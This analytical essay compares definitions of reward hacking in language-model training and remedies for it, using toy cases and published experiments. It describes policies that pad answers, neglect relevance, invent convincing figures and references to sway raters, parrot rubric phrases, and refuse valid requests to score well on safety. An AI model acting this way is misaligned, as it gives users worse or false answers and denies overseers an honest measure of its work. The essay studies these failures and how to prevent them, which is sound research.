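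In another experiment, Yang and colleagues intervened on the boxed final answer in mathematics solutions, which they call the "true reward-determining factor". They replaced correct answers with wrong ones and wrong answers with correct ones, leaving the working unchanged. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1 per cent of the first group and rose in 86.6 per cent of the second, compared with 65.0 and 63.7 per cent for the ordinary model. The edits caused these changes in score, but they changed the true reward by definition, because the benchmark counts a solution as right if its final answer is right. A stricter teacher would give little credit to a correct answer that follows faulty working, and by that standard many of the "corrected" solutions would still be bad.

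Yang and colleagues also prove that the causal factors can be recovered under certain conditions, one of which is that the reward depends on those factors in the same way in every environment, such as every set of raters or writers. This is automatically true if the reward is merit by a fixed standard. If the reward is the raters' verdict, the condition is an empirical assumption, and replacing experts with novices could make it false.

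The theorem also requires the learned causal part to have the same distribution in every environment. If that part contains what makes answers good, answer quality must also have the same distribution in every environment, which fails if one environment has a better writer. The training loss has no term that compares environments, so the theorem describes what a representation that meets its conditions would recover but doesn't show that CausalRM will find one.

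The theorem's last condition requires the causal factors to be a minimal summary for predicting the reward, meaning that no two values could be merged without losing information about it. If attributes constitute quality through V = F × M, different combinations of F and M can give the same quality, so a minimal summary merges them. Only V itself then remains, perhaps on a different scale, and the theorem would guarantee recovery of quality but not of the factuality and relevance that make it up. If the reward is instead a noisy verdict, and factuality and relevance affect its probabilities in different ways, a minimal summary may have to keep them apart.

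## What the distinction changes in the definition of reward hacking

Methods that make a reward model ignore length are meant to prevent reward hacking, and their designers often describe hacking in causal terms. Srivastava and colleagues blame it on attributes that correlate with quality but do not cause it. Yang and colleagues, who introduced CausalRM, blame features that "do not causally influence the true reward". If these explanations are read as a definition, a policy hacks a reward model when it gains reward through attributes that correlate with quality but do not cause it.

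If quality means merit, factuality and relevance are part of quality rather than causes of it, and the definition becomes absurd. A policy that earned a higher score by getting its facts right would count as reward hacking, just like a policy that pads its answers.

If quality means the raters' verdict, the definition has the opposite problem and counts too little as hacking. Factuality is a cause of the verdict when raters notice errors, but so is length when long answers impress them. A policy that raises its ratings by padding its answers would be using a cause of quality, so the definition wouldn't count this as hacking, and it would exclude more such behavior the easier raters are to sway.

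### Adding "or constitute"

The obvious fix is to define hacking as gaining reward through attributes that neither cause nor constitute quality. If quality means merit, correcting errors no longer counts as hacking under this definition, but padding still does.

The repair ignores the direction in which an attribute changes. If the standard includes conciseness, length is part of quality. A policy that doubles the length of its answers to raise its reward model score is therefore not hacking under the repaired definition, even though the extra words make the answers worse. Requiring the attribute to change in the direction that improves quality would fix this.

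A worse problem arises when the reward covers only part of what matters. Suppose a developer rewards factuality alone, measured as the share of a response's claims that are true. The policy starts with responses that make ten claims, six of them true, so F = 0.6, and M = 0.8. It then learns to add 70 truisms to each response. Now 76 of 80 claims are true and F = 0.95, but M has fallen to 0.3. Quality drops from 0.48 to 0.285. The policy earned all of its extra reward through factuality, which is part of quality and moved in the right direction, so the repaired definition doesn't count this as hacking. (The response also got longer, but the reward doesn't depend on length, and replacing risky claims with truisms would work too.)

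If the policy had instead raised F to 0.95 by checking its facts, with M still at 0.8, quality would have risen to 0.76. The reward would have been the same and would have come from the same attribute. No list of approved attributes can distinguish these two policies, because they differ in what happened to relevance.

Exempting the causes of quality is also risky. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can collect a small reward at an intermediate goal for as long as it stays there. The final goal gives a much larger reward, but after reaching it the agent must spend a very long time in a state with little reward. The agent therefore gets the highest average reward by staying at the intermediate goal. Similarly, looking things up may cause better answers, but a policy rewarded for every search might keep searching and never answer.

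### What happens to the parts a proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) explain in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* why a policy would neglect relevance in this way. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives an agent a proxy that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but they all use up the same limited resource. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were not, the agent could lower it further, spend the freed resource on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

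Their example is a recommendation system whose value is the sum of ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The sum is highest when each is 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

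A second theorem gives two conditions under which the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. The first is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The toy case is milder because V can't go below 0.

The trade-off itself carries over. Suppose a response has limited room, so that F + M can be at most 1.4. A policy that starts at F = 0.6 and M = 0.8 and trades relevance for factuality first raises quality from 0.48 to 0.49, when both attributes reach 0.7. Every further gain in factuality lowers quality, to 0.40 when F reaches 1. A developer who checked quality only early in training would conclude that rewarding factuality was working.

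### Comparing policies instead of attributes

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that mentions neither causes nor attributes. A proxy is hackable, relative to a true reward and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Here J is a policy's average reward. Going from the original policy π to π′, which adds truisms, raises the proxy from 0.6 to 0.95 but lowers quality from 0.48 to 0.285. Factuality is therefore a hackable proxy for F × M.

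Skalse and colleagues also ask when a designer can safely leave terms out. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Leaving out the kitchen can never reverse a ranking, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms.

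That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The theorem applies to a language model with a limit on length, because the model picks each word with some probability.

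This condition is extremely hard to meet. A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks individual responses exactly as V does. Suppose the proxy is V². A policy whose responses all have a quality of 0.6 averages 0.36 on the proxy. A policy that writes responses of quality 0.9 and 0.1 equally often averages 0.41 on the proxy, but its average quality is only 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that training on a hackable proxy needn't lead to hacking. They recommend restricting the available policies or limiting optimisation. The definition also does not explain why a reversal occurs. A reversal that comes from a preference for long answers counts the same as one that comes from leaving out relevance, though a developer would fix them differently.

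Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, add a requirement that the proxy be reasonable to begin with. If someone trained a policy on the true reward multiplied by −1, the results would be terrible, but few people would call that hacking. Their definition starts from a base policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy R̃ has to be positively correlated with the true reward R across the base policy's behaviour:

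r = average of [(R̃ − mean of R̃) / σ(R̃)] × [(R − mean of R) / σ(R)] > 0.

The averages and the standard deviations σ all refer to the base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(base, R).

To apply this to the toy case, suppose the base policy writes three kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Share | F (the proxy) | M | V |
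|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, many errors | 49.5% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Relevant, few errors | 49.5% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Mostly truisms | 1% | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.285 |

Under the base policy, factuality F averages about 0.60 and quality V about 0.48, and the correlation between them is about 0.96. The policy that maximises F writes only truisms. Its quality is 0.285, lower than the base policy's, so it counts as reward hacking by this definition, even though the correlation makes factuality look like an excellent proxy.

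The definition locates the failure in answers that the base policy rarely writes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose a penalty for straying from the base policy. The developer maximises

average proxy reward − λ × √χ², with λ = σ(R̃) × √(1 − r²).

For a policy that always gives one kind of answer, χ² is 1/p − 1, where p is that answer's share under the base policy. It is 99 for the truisms and about 1 for the accurate, relevant answers. With λ at about 0.059, the truisms score 0.95 − 0.58 = 0.37 and the accurate, relevant answers score 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74. The penalty makes the policy favour the better answers, although the formula does not measure relevance.

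In an experiment with language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The base policy's true reward was 16.4. Training on the proxy reduced it to 9.2 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.8 with the usual KL penalty and to 16.9 with the χ² penalty.

The correlation doesn't capture how factuality (F) relates to quality (V). If the base policy wrote truisms more often, F would be a worse proxy for V but just as much a part of it. The threshold is also lenient. A policy that ends up at a quality of 0.49 when it could have reached 0.76 doesn't count as reward hacking, because it still beats the base policy.

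### Causal Goodhart and a proxy that is part of the goal

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- **Regressional.** Choosing high values of an imperfect measure also means choosing its errors.
- **Extremal.** Optimisation leads to unusual cases, where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds.
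- **Causal.** An intervention breaks the link between them.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent with its own aims exploits the measure.

The causal kind has three forms, in which someone intervenes on a shared cause of the measure and the goal, on a variable that connects them, or on the measure itself. A teacher who changes students' test scores without teaching them anything intervenes on the measure itself.

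*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies causal Goodhart to the length of answers. Length might be correlated with quality because informativeness affects both. If so, favouring long answers makes answers longer but no better. Informativeness is arguably part of an answer's quality rather than a cause of it, but the diagnosis still holds, because it requires only that adding words doesn't add information.

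A proxy that is part of the goal is different. Manheim and Garrabrant come closest to it with what they call an "ignored additional cause", where the goal depends on several factors and the measure tracks only some of them. Their simple model is

goal = X + measure + noise.

This describes the neglect of relevance if X is relevance, the measure is factuality, and a product replaces the sum. They list it among the non-causal effects, which lead to regressional or extremal failures. That seems right, even though "cause" is the wrong word for how factuality contributes to V. At any fixed relevance above 0, greater factuality always means greater quality, so no intervention can break the link between factuality and quality. The mistake is to assume that relevance will stay fixed. When F + M can be at most 1.4, rewarding factuality raises quality until factuality reaches 0.7 and lowers it beyond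 that, which is an extremal failure.

The same case could also count as adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "cobra effect", in which an agent responds to an incentive by changing something that the person offering it had assumed would stay constant. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A policy that sacrifices relevance to gain factuality fits this description fairly well. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) calls the four categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" when applied to language models. Quality could fall under any of the four, so assigning a category requires evidence about the mechanism.

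### Four cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on specific cases. In each case, the policy starts at F = 0.6, M = 0.8 and V = 0.48, and its proxy reward rises during training.

The policy pads every answer by restating its conclusion at the end. F, M and V stay the same, but the reward model gives a higher score because it has learned to favour length.

**Neglect.** The developer rewards only factuality, and the policy fills its answers with truisms. V falls to 0.285.

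**Believed falsehoods.** The policy invents precise figures and references, which raters find convincing and don't check. F falls to 0.4 and V to 0.32, but the raters' approval rises, and the reward model learns from that approval. Sycophancy can work similarly when raters share the user's mistake.

**Rubric wording.** A medical rubric gives credit for advice to consult a healthcare provider. The policy adds this advice to every answer, even one about how vaccines work. M falls to 0.7 and V to 0.42. Shan and Shao call this linguistic reward hacking, in which a response satisfies the literal wording of a criterion but violates its intended meaning. In their other examples, one policy refuses valid requests to score well on safety, and another repeats the rubric's wording in phrases such as "I have ensured safety". They present the category as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an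 established finding.

The table also includes an honest correction, in which the policy checks its facts and V rises to 0.76. In the last two columns, V is treated as the true reward, and each proxy is assumed to be correlated with V under the base policy.

| Case | Causal definition, quality as merit | Causal definition, quality as verdict | Neither causes nor constitutes | Skalse and colleagues: ranking reversed | Laidlaw and colleagues: below base policy |
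|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest correction | Hacking | No | No | No | No |
| Padding | Hacking | Only if length doesn't sway raters | Hacking | No | No |
| Neglect | Hacking | No | No | Hacking | Hacking |
| Believed falsehoods | Hacking | No | Hacking | Hacking | Hacking |
| Rubric wording | Hacking | Only if the advice doesn't sway raters | Hacking | Hacking | Hacking |

The causal definition does badly on either reading of quality. The repaired definition misses neglect, and the last two columns miss padding, because padding doesn't make the answer worse. A proxy that favours length is still hackable in the sense used by Skalse and colleagues, since a long, bad answer can outscore a short, good one, but moving from the original policy to the padded one does not reverse a ranking. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's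 law weak when optimising a measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Padding is a weak case here, and the other three cases are strong.

The choice of true reward matters as much as the choice of definition. If a developer takes the raters' approval as the true reward, falsehoods that the raters believe count as successes in the last two columns. If the developer takes the rubric total as the true reward, adding the medical advice also counts as a success, because the rubric's author decided that the advice earns credit.

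All four cases fit a simpler definition, under which a policy hacks a proxy when it gains proxy reward without gaining quality by the stated standard. Applying it requires no view about what causes or constitutes quality, but it handles mixed cases poorly. If a policy's score doubles while its quality rises from 0.48 to 0.50, the definition doesn't count this as hacking, even though much of the new score may be due to padding. A developer can find out how much by removing the padding and scoring the answers again, which answers a causal question about the score, not about quality.

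In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) apply a test of this kind to individual responses. In one experiment, the program that marked mathematics answers accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and models learned to put a minus sign in front of their answers. The researchers marked the responses again with a program that lacked the loophole. They counted a response as hacked if it had earned the reward from the first program but failed the second.

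### Matching the remedy to the case

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) sorts causal remedies into those that weaken the influence of spurious attributes on the score and those that strengthen the influence of intended ones. Remedies of the first kind suit padding. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which user engagement increases both the length of a response and the quality of its content, while preferences depend only on content. A reward model given the exact length but an imperfect measure of content assigns length a weight of about 0.53, so each extra unit of length adds about 0.53 to the score without improving the content. A statistical correction brings the weight to about 0, which is right because length has no effect on preferences here. If the standard rewarded conciseness,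 the right weight would be negative.

Neither kind of causal remedy helps with neglect. There is no spurious attribute to weaken, and strengthening the influence of factuality would encourage more truisms. An invariance penalty on factuality would be worse, because it would train the reward model to ignore part of quality. The developer needs to put relevance into the reward or stop the policy from reducing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted attributes stay fixed, gains on a suitable proxy are true gains, as when F rises to 0.95 with M still at 0.8. They admit that this is hard to arrange without a full list of what the proxy omits.

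Their other suggestion is to keep changing the proxy so that it rewards the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. At F = 0.6 and M = 0.8, an extra 0.01 of factuality adds 0.008 to quality and an extra 0.01 of relevance adds 0.006. If both take the same resources, factuality is the better target until it overtakes relevance, and then the developer should switch. The guarantee covers only small steps by an agent that doesn't waste resources, so the developer has to update the proxy often enough to keep the steps small.

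A developer can also learn the missing part from people's preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original proxy and add a correction:

repaired reward = proxy + g.

People compare the current policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and the method fits g to their choices. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour instead of raising the score of the better one. This suits proxies that overrate behaviour, such as factuality, because F is never lower than F × M. The correction factuality needs is F × M − F, which is −0.12 for the original answer and −0.665 for the truisms. In simulated decision tasks, the method matched or beat alternatives that learned a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer comparisons. Whether it would work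 as well for language models is an open question.

When raters believe falsehoods, they need sources, time to check them, or relevant expertise to produce better labels. Correcting for length would help only where length made the falsehoods convincing. Staying close to the base policy would limit the damage, but it wouldn't give the reward model any information about which claims are true.

With rubrics, a developer first has to find out whether the judge is misapplying the criteria or the criteria themselves are flawed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models on medical and science questions, with another model judging whether each answer met the criteria. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected.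 With a weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions, while with a strong judge it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

The judges made three kinds of error. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion (36.0 per cent of errors), credited claims that the answer only implied (34.6 per cent), or accepted something on roughly the right topic (29.4 per cent). The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

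A better judge did not fix what the rubric left out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. When they marked with the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. They also rated the answers on seven-point scales:

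| Aspect | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

This looks very much like neglect. Completeness is a real part of a good medical answer, and the model's answers became more complete as other parts got worse. Most of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward including something. The trained model met more of these (42.5 per cent, up from 27.6) and slightly fewer of the criteria for being correct or leaving things out. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and they ran each training setup only once. The judges without a rubric were also language models, whose standards may differ from doctors'.

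A common way to monitor hacking would miss this problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines hacking as catering to the training judge's preferences, and measures it by the gap between that judge's scores and a stronger judge's. The gap reveals criteria the training judge wrongly credits. But if both judges use the same rubric, neither deducts points for a fault the rubric doesn't mention.

When the criteria are at fault, the developer has to rewrite them. The medical criterion could give credit for recommending a doctor only when the reader's situation calls for one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which lists self-praise among the tricks that policies learn, mentions two other options, rubrics that change during training and criteria that penalise specific faults. Shan and Shao suggest scoring each answer against several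 plausible versions of a rubric, since a stock phrase that satisfies one version may fail another, but they regard this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.
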